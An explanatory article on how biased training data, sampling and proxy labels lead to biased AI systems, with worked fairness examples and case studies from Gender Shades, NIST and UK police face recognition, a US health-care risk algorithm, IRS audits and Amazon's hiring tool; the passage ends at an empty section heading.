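# Garbage in, garbage out: how biased training data produces biased AI systems

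## What "garbage in, garbage out" means for a trained model

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Faulty examples can therefore produce a faulty rule, a problem people often describe with the old computing proverb "garbage in, garbage out". They tend to explain two well-known cases this way. Twitter used a model to crop the photos in its users' feeds, and the crops favoured white faces. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, tended to continue sentences about Muslims with violence and terrorism. It is harder to tell how far the data caused either result than the proverb implies.

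### The proverb

The idea that bad input produces bad output is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. Babbage could not understand the "confusion of ideas" behind the question. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* starts the history of the proverb with this exchange.

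The earliest known appearance of the phrase in print is in the Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. The article, which Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces at length, is about the soldiers who ran the US Army's computers. One of them, William D. Mellin, explained that a "sloppily programmed" problem gives an incorrect answer because the machine cannot think for itself and so cannot correct the programmer's mistakes. For Mellin, the garbage was bad programming. The meaning that lasted was bad data, and by October 1961 the Virginian-Pilot was applying the phrase to a machine at a naval supply centre whose reliability depended on the information people fed into it.

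Several books credit George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, with the phrase. Fuechsel wrote in 2004 that he had come up with it while teaching a course in 1958 or 1959, after the Hammond article, and asked his readers whether he had been the first. According to Atlas Obscura, an anonymous editor credited Fuechsel on Wikipedia without a source in 2007, a book repeated the claim three years later, and Wikipedia then cited the book.

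Some people distrusted the saying early on. In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained to the Los Angeles Times that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system ought to have controls on its input, processing and output. A 1969 congressional report, which the National Library of Medicine exhibits, expressed concern about laypeople who took the acronym to mean "Garbage in, gospel out". Patton's complaint still holds. Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, makes much the same one in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2026). She lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" as a myth because it presents data as the only cause.

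### A rule that comes from examples

A payroll program multiplies hours by an hourly wage. If a clerk types 400 hours instead of 40, one worker's payslip is ten times too large. The program still multiplies correctly, so the next worker gets the right pay if the clerk types their hours correctly. Correcting the first worker's hours removes the error.

A trained model works differently. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use a bank's loan system as their running example. Say the bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income and debts, and a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is whether the person repaid. The bank keeps 300 records for a final test and 100 for comparing different versions of the model. The other 600 are the training data, the examples from which the model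 gets its behaviour. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and it turns an applicant's inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts those numbers until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. In deployment, the bank uses the finished model to score new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet, and lends to everyone above a cut-off it has chosen.

*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) describes a loan model trained on American repayment data from 1931 to 2023. Its makers do not consider how a financial system that discriminated against women and non-white borrowers may have affected repayment. A woman who applies today fills in her form correctly, so her input contains no garbage. She can still get too low a score, because the fault is in the model's parameters, which were set during training. Checking forms more carefully will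 not fix this, and the next applicant like her will get the same treatment.

Better training on the same records won't help either. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that even a "perfect" model, with no error on a biased training dataset, would reflect the bias. The same is true of a model that makes no errors on new records with the same make-up. The bank's 300 test records therefore offer little protection, because they came from the same filing cabinet as the other 600.

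Mellin's version of the proverb arguably fits machine learning better than the one that replaced it. Training on bad examples amounts to bad programming, because a model's behavior comes from its examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that some people use the word "bias" as a plain description and others as an accusation, and that this confusion had hampered debate. They use the word in an older, more neutral sense, to mean "deviation from a standard", so whether a system counts as biased depends on which standard the speaker has in mind.

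Statistical bias is a systematic deviation from the true value, as when a courier company's delivery estimates are always two hours too early. Dataset bias is a skew in the data, for instance in how many people from each group it includes. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of software that classifies facial expressions, distinguishes dataset bias from bias in a model's predictions. Unfair treatment is a deviation from a moral or legal norm and is probably what most people mean when they call a system biased.

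These three often occur together, but none implies another. The courier's estimates are equally wrong for every customer, so no one is treated worse than anyone else, and the cause may be a poor assumption about traffic rather than skewed records. Statisticians sometimes add this kind of bias on purpose. Lasso regression, a common technique, shrinks a model's weights so that a few unusual cases have less effect on its predictions. This introduces some systematic error, but it is worthwhile when the predictions become steadier by more than that.

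A dataset can be skewed without causing harm. Hospital records show more prostate cancer among men than among women, and Waters and Honenberger classify this as an acceptable bias that needs no action. Unfair treatment can also occur without inaccurate statistics or a skewed dataset. A bank could train its model on error-free, evenly balanced records, get accurate scores for everyone, and still treat applicants from one part of town unfairly by requiring a higher score from them.

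The international standard ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment, which would cover harmless cases as well as unjust ones. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) cites that definition and notes that even scientific papers tend to use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. This confusion matters in practice because, as *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) points out, an engineer who removes one type of bias may not have made the system ethically better.

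The difficult cases are those in which the data are accurate but people object to the world they describe. In 2018, women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an early version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, leaves it to the people affected by the results to decide whether an image search for "CEO" should show women in the same proportion, and accepts that they may decide it should not. Google had by then changed its results to show more women.

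### Kinds of harm

Looking at a page of search results doesn't make anyone lose a job, so the objection to the 5% must be to some other kind of harm. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford distinguished two kinds in "The Trouble with Bias", a 2017 keynote at a large machine-learning conference. Allocative harm is being refused a good or service, such as a loan or medical care. Representational harm comes from how a system shows or describes a group, for example by stereotyping its members or leaving them out.

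One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag mention a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records to people who searched for African American names. The harm is allocative if the advertisements lead to discrimination against loan applicants, but they spread a racial stereotype even if no lender sees them. Allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to measure, but the immediate harm from the photo crops and GPT-3's sentences about Muslims is representational.

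### Equal rates and equal errors

To say how large a disparity is, researchers need a measure, and the two most common ones can disagree about the same model. Demographic parity is the condition that a system favours members of each group at the same rate. One can express it as a ratio:

parity ratio = (share of group B that the system favours) ÷ (share of group A that the system favours)

A ratio of 1 means parity. The other approach counts mistakes. In the loan example, the false negative rate is the share of people who get no loan among those who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share who get a loan among those who would not have repaid. Error rates are equal when both figures are the same in each group.

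Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and for historical reasons 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, how many get a loan | 48 | 24 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, how many get a loan | 4 | 7 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
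| All loans | 52 | 31 |

The error rates are identical. The parity ratio is 0.31 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.60, which is a long way from parity.

The bank could fix the ratio by making 52 loans in group B as well. Only 30 people there would repay, so at least 22 loans would go to people who would not, and the false positive rate would rise from 10% to at least 31%. Or it could cut group A to 31 loans and refuse at least 29 of the 60 good borrowers. Critics commonly complain that fairness measures level down in this way. Birhane's encyclopedia entry says they often achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by lowering the better-served groups to the level of the rest.

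A better model would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and *f* the share of bad borrowers who get one. The group's overall loan rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap between the two loan rates is (*t* − *f*) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>). Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the difference between 52 loans and 31. The gap vanishes only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the model does not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

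The best measure depends on the use. Suresh and Guttag think that decisions independent of group might make sense in hiring, where the law forbids employers to consider race or gender, but would be wrong in medicine, where either can matter to understanding a patient's symptoms. Error rates are calculated by comparing decisions with the correct answers, so if the labels are wrong, the error rates are too. Demographic parity doesn't require a correct answer, which makes it the natural measure for cropping a photo with two faces, where neither crop is the right one.

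### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased", though they don't call it false, because it treats data as separate from the process that produced it and hides the other places where things go wrong. Bias can enter through who is sampled, how the data is labeled, how the model is trained, and how people use the output. Their framework divides these further into seven sources of harm and represents the path from the world to a decision as a chain of mathematical functions.

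The bank's trouble may start before it collects any records. If the world is unjust, accurate records will reproduce the injustice, which is called historical bias. Sampling then determines whose records the bank has. If the sample includes too few members of a group for the model to work well on them, the result is representation bias. The bank must also represent creditworthiness with something it can record, such as repayment. Measurement bias arises when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for creditworthiness, or a worse one for some groups than for others.

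Training produces the model, a function *f*. Aggregation bias occurs when a single rule covers groups for whom the same inputs mean different things. An irregular income, for example, may be a bad sign for a salaried clerk but normal for a farmer. Learning bias occurs when a design choice, such as aiming only for overall accuracy, widens the gaps between groups. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative data, which lets a bad model pass. Finally, a function *h* turns the model's score into a decision, often with a person involved. Deployment bias occurs when, for example, the bank sets interest rates with a score it designed for yes-or-no approval. The decisions also affect the next round of data, which won't include repayment records for people who were refused loans.

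Separating the functions matters most when somebody tries to repair a system. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues. One is building a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records, and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance on women improves. Her co-worker is building a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as the labels, and finds that it rates women as less suitable. He adds many more women too, but nothing changes. Adding data altered *s*, but his problem was in *t*, because the new examples came with the same kind of ratings as the old. The two models had shown much the same symptom, and neither colleague could have found the cause from the outputs alone.

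## People missing from the training data

The heart-attack model in Suresh and Guttag's story improved once its builder added records of more women, so the problem was too few examples of women. Such a shortage can hurt a small group even when every record and label is correct. Training reduces the average error, to which a small group contributes little, and the model has few examples for learning what is particular to that group. Researchers have demonstrated this in controlled experiments. The evidence is weaker for the commercial face-recognition systems that people usually cite, because the outsiders who tested them could not see the training data.

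### How a low average hides a high error

With two groups in the training data, the average that training minimises is

average error = (A's share of the data × error on A) + (B's share of the data × error on B)

Each additional group adds its own term. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can follow one of two rules. Rule 1 is wrong for 2% of group A and 20% of group B, and rule 2 is wrong for 5% of each group.

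| B's share of the data | Average error, rule 1 | Average error, rule 2 | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18% | 5% | Rule 1 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 5% | Rule 1 |
| One sixth | 5% | 5% | Either |
| 30% | 7.4% | 5% | Rule 2 |

If *b* is B's share, rule 1's average error is 2% + 18% × *b*, which reaches 5% when *b* is one sixth. Below that share, training picks rule 1 at B's expense. When B's share is very small, its results hardly affect the average. If B made up 1% of the data, a rule that erred on 2% of A and on every member of B would average 2.98% and still beat rule 2.

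This can happen even when the data match the population perfectly. If B is 10% of both the population and the data, training still picks rule 1. Undercounting B can make the model worse on average, not only for B. If B is 30% of users but only 10% of the data, training still picks rule 1, which errs on 7.4% of users, whereas rule 2 would err on 5%.

The example assumes that the model must apply one rule to everybody. A more flexible model might apply rule 1 to A and a better rule to B, which would remove the trade-off. Large neural networks often have the capacity to do this, but they need enough examples of B to learn the better rule.

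### Too few examples to learn from

How many are enough? Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on a group *g* as a sum of three terms:

error on *g* ≈ σ<sub>g</sub>² × *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>−p</sup> + τ<sub>g</sub>² × *n*<sup>−q</sup> + δ<sub>g</sub>

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together. The term with *n*<sub>g</sub> is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ<sub>g</sub>, and the exponent *p* sets how fast it shrinks. If *p* is 0.5, four times as many examples cut it in half. The term with *n* is the error that examples from any group can reduce, since some of what a model has to learn is the same for everyone. Its size depends on τ<sub>g</sub>, and *q* sets how fast it shrinks. The last term, δ<sub>g</sub>, is the error that remains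 however much data of the same kind the developers collect.

If a training set has 900 examples from A and 100 from B, *p* is 0.5, and the constants are the same for both groups, then the shared term and the floor are equal, but B's own-group term is three times as large as A's. If σ<sub>g</sub> is zero, the groups do not differ in any way that matters to the task, so being rare does not put B at a disadvantage.

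Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the mix, from all of one group to all of the other. In one dataset, the model had to classify photos of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its overall performance got sharply worse when less than a fifth of the photos came from patients aged 55 or over. Across the middle range of mixes, overall performance barely changed in any of the datasets, but performance on the separate groups could change considerably. Because the researchers controlled the mix, this is direct evidence that a shortage of examples causes errors.

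Missing data hurts a model's performance on the missing group more in some datasets than in others. In a set of animal and vehicle photos, the fitted formula had almost no shared term, so vehicle photos did next to nothing for the model's performance on animals. For book reviews, the total amount of data mattered more than the genre it came from. In the skin photos, images of older patients helped with younger ones, but images of younger patients hardly helped with older ones. The exponents also differed a great deal. Taken at face value, they imply that halving the own-group term would require about 4.4 times as many animal photos, but 32 times as many photos of older patients' skin. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading the estimates this way, since a range of values fits the data.

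*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that a group's share of the training data matters when the model's internal representations separate that group from the others, and reports that this matches results across a range of datasets and models. It rejects the standard assumption that under-represented groups always benefit from more data. Its impact statement warns that people could misuse the finding to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

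Even a developer who cares only about average error has no good reason to neglect small groups when collecting data. Rolf and colleagues prove that, if their formula holds with the same constants for every group, the training set that minimizes average error gives small groups at least their share of the population, and usually more. With *p* at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples. An extra example from a small group reduces that group's error by more than an extra example from a large group reduces the large group's error. The difference is enough to outweigh the small group's lower weight in the average. This result is part of the argument for using balanced collection and reweighting as fixes.

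### Gender Shades

The best-known case of under-representation concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two collections of faces, IJB-A and Adience, that researchers used as standard tests. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could have misjudged every one of them and still scored above 95%.

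Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more even benchmark from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They ran it through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru found these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
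| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Camera exposure alone seems unlikely to explain the gaps, although default camera settings often suit light skin and can leave dark faces short of detail. Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the South African photos, which had consistent lighting and included many people of both skin types, and the gaps persisted. Face++ also did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, which is hard to explain if exposure were the problem.

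That makes bad photography an unlikely cause, but it doesn't establish that missing data was the cause, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from the outside. IJB-A and Adience show what kind of faces people in the field were testing on, which explains how such large errors could go unnoticed, but they are only weak evidence of what the three companies had trained on.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released improved versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, erred on 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies had responded to Gender Shades by collecting more data on the groups they served badly, and this often raised their overall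 accuracy too. If so, the companies roughly tested whether adding the missing people reduces errors, which is better evidence than the original study provided. But they did this in private and may have changed other things in the same release.

### What NIST's tests show now

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. Face-recognition software scores how similar two photos are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match links photos of two different people, while a false negative is a failure to link two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false negatives.

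In a large 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition algorithms submitted by developers and found that most showed differences between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false-match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men. The association stresses that all of these rates are low. That is true for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but a search through 1,000 photos at a rate of 0.1% would produce about one false match on average.

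*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that new algorithms had taken the lead on several of NIST's benchmarks, but demographic disparities persisted. NIST now measures false matches on high-quality portraits, always comparing two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates how many times higher the rate is in the worst-affected group than in the least-affected group.

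NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes the causes of false negatives from those of false matches. False negatives depend strongly on the photo. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and if it isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person, it will photograph the face at an angle. Better training data would not be the natural remedy for these problems. False-match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good, because an algorithm's similarity scores can run higher for one group than for another. NIST writes that this "can" happen when the training images under-represent a group, so it is naming a possible cause rather than reporting a finding about any particular algorithm.

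In NIST's 2019 results, many algorithms had higher false-match rates for East Asian faces than for white ones, but a number of algorithms from Asian developers did not. Those developers probably trained on more Asian faces, which may explain the difference. However, NIST had not seen their training data and said that its study did not examine cause and effect.

### The UK police database

British police search for suspects by comparing a photo, often from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million pictures of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of tests, published in December 2025. The searches use version 5.5 of software from the company Cognitec.

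The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. Testers searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. When a volunteer's own picture was in the database and no minimum match score was set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

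The testers then searched for each volunteer with that person's own picture left out, so that anyone the software returned was a false match. These are the shares of searches that returned at least one person at three thresholds:

| | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
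| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women at certain settings, a ratio that comes from the 0.8 column. The ratio is imprecise because the test included 82 white women with about ten photos each, so their 0.1% rate amounts to roughly one false match. One or two more would have at least halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, since the difference between white volunteers and the rest was far too large to be due to chance.

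At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for anybody, but it missed more people who were in the database, and it missed them unevenly. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. The threshold affects how much harm a difference in scores does, and what kind, but it doesn't cause the difference. The software was best at finding Asian volunteers who were in the database and, at a lower threshold, also much more likely to falsely match those who were not, as one would expect if its scores for Asian faces were generally high, a pattern NIST describes.

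Photo quality doesn't explain the gap well either. The volunteers' photos were generally good, although most were taken in uncontrolled lighting. If underexposure were the cause, it would have had to affect the photos of Black women but largely not those of Black men. The make-up of the database can't be the cause, because the testers had balanced it.

Under-representation in Cognitec's training data is a reasonable suspicion, but it is unproven, because the laboratory's report does not discuss what Cognitec trained on and nobody retrained the software on a different mix to see whether the gap closed. Age may also be involved, as well as race and sex. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.5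 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since reached version 5.9, with improvements in NIST's tests. Any improvement might come from better data, better methods or both.

Who ends up under suspicion also depends on whom the police search for. In the figures the laboratory used, Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests among the six groups and white men for 69%. If searches followed the same pattern, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7, and white men 29%. If each group were searched for equally often, Black women's share would be 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search photos can matter more than the bias in the algorithm.

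Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review by the laboratory in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The UK's data-protection regulator heard about the bias only in late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

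The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office wrote that when a person is in the database, the software finds them more than 99% of the time at the police setting. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are wide.

The Home Office responded by buying a different algorithm, which it said police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups, and by asking the police inspectorate to investigate. It also relied on officers to check each result, since police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still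 more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. Inspectors also found officers searching with blurred photos and photos of several people at once. The laboratory measured its error rates using good photos of volunteers, so those rates may not hold for everyday police work.

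## Labels that record the wrong thing

A training set can include plenty of people from every group, with every entry correct, and still produce a model that treats one group badly. This can happen when the label is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In Suresh and Guttag's story, adding women's résumés did not improve the hiring model because its labels were assessors' ratings, a poor stand-in for ability. Hospitals that want to measure illness have billing records instead, and Twitter's photo-cropping model learned from eye-tracking records, which show only where people looked. The best evidence that a label caused bias in a deployed system comes from health care, where researchers could change the label and compare the results.

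### Correct predictions of the wrong quantity

Suppose a health programme wants to help the patients with the greatest medical need, and trains a model to predict what each patient will cost. Each unit of need leads to $1,000 of recorded cost in group A but $700 in group B, whose members find it harder to get to a doctor. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000.

| Medical need | Predicted and actual cost, group A | Admitted? | Predicted and actual cost, group B | Admitted? |
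|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $6,000 | No | $4,200 | No |
| 7 | $7,000 | Yes | $4,900 | No |
| 9 | $9,000 | Yes | $6,300 | No |
| 10 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,000 | Yes |

Every prediction in the table is exactly right, yet a patient from group A gets in at need 7, while a patient from group B must reach need 10. The need required is the cut-off divided by the group's cost per unit of need. For group B, that is 7,000 ÷ 700 = 10.

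A million more records from group B would only confirm the figure of $700. Reweighting, which makes some records count for more in training, would not change it. An accuracy check would also find nothing wrong, because for a group B patient with a need of 9, the prediction and the bill would both be $6,300. An auditor would have to measure need to find the fault.

A model that predicts cost more accurately can be less fair. Suppose the groups are equally large and equally ill, and the inputs reflect need but don't reveal who belongs to which group. The best single estimate is then $850 per unit of need. This model gets everybody's cost wrong, but it admits both groups at the same need, about 8.2. If the developers add postcodes that reveal group membership, the cost predictions improve, but one group is admitted at a need of 7 and the other at 10.

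### The health-care algorithm

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used one. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as data on the patients' later health, whereas outsiders can usually test only a finished product.

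The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors decided whether to enrol their patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015.

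At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. As in the invented example, someone checking the predictions against cost would have found little wrong.

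The explanation was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients' care still cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, so comparing averages alone would have hidden this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

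The best-known figure from the study is that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a simulation which swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. It measures the size of the disparity, and no new label produced it. To test the label itself, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. These are the results for the patients each model ranked in the top 3%:

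| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since only the label changed, it must have caused the difference. The illness label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but that group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending.

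The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined cost with health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new label is probably still imperfect, because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so barriers to care can reduce recorded illness as well as spending.

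A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, proposes a statistical measure that developers could use to choose between labels before deployment, provided they have a second label to try. On this measure, Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the model predicted cost, but not when it predicted chronic conditions.

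### Tax audits

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong choice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated, mainly from returns for the 2014 tax year, that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

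Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. The main programme for auditing them looked for people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which the tax agency can pay out even to someone who owes no tax. People can also underpay by hiding income. To compare the two targets, Elzayn and colleagues trained models on audits of randomly selected taxpayers, then simulated auditing the same share of claimants with each:

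| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

A model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the real racial gap in audits, while one that predicted all underreported tax reversed it. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, but the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers had to imitate its system rather than retrain it. They also found signs that the design of the prediction model added to the gap. Even so, the results are strong evidence that the choice of what to predict affected the gap. "Garbage in" is a poor description of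 this problem because the overclaimed credits were real.

### Past decisions as labels

Employers often have records of whom they hired, but not of who would have done the job well. Amazon's abandoned recruiting model is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club.

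Amazon edited the programs to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the tool would find other ways to discriminate. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Dastin also reported that the tool's results were almost random.

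The phrase "stopped using" overstates the evidence. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired.

The cause is uncertain too. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written by Goodman for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like past ones is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another possible explanation. A model that lacks some job-relevant information correlated with gender may use gendered words as a substitute, even if the labels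 are fair. Amazon never published its models or data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Isley and colleagues did show how prejudice in past decisions can get into a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and deliberately corrupted them. On average, men gained *b* points and women lost *b*, with some random variation. The researchers then trained models on the corrupted scores without telling them anyone's gender, and ran a matched-pair test, which compares a model's outputs for two inputs that differ only in a group cue. Here the cues were names, pronouns and other signs of gender. For a model that fits the corrupted scores perfectly, they derived

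advantage of the male version = advantage without corruption + 2*b* × *r*

where *r* is how far changing the cues shifts the probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. If the inputs reveal nothing about gender, *r* is zero and the corruption adds nothing to the gap between the two versions. Here *r* was 0.91, because the numerical summaries of the application documents identified gender almost perfectly. Nearly all of the injected bias passed into the model. When *b* reached 2.5 points, on a scale where most applicants scored between 10 and 17, almost no women remained in the top fifth.

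The same experiment supports the researchers' alternative explanation of the Amazon case. With no injected bias, the model scored the male version of an application about 0.6 points lower than the female version, although the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap between applicants with similar qualifications. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also reports that biased labels do more harm when other inputs reveal group membership. In two datasets where those inputs revealed little about group membership, even the highest level of label bias tested made no significant difference to fairness.

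Regulators have begun to object to labels of this kind. In July 2025, the lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One allegation in the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, was that Earnest had designed a student-loan model at least partly to replicate arbitrary and unfair decisions on earlier applications. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

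### Opinions as labels

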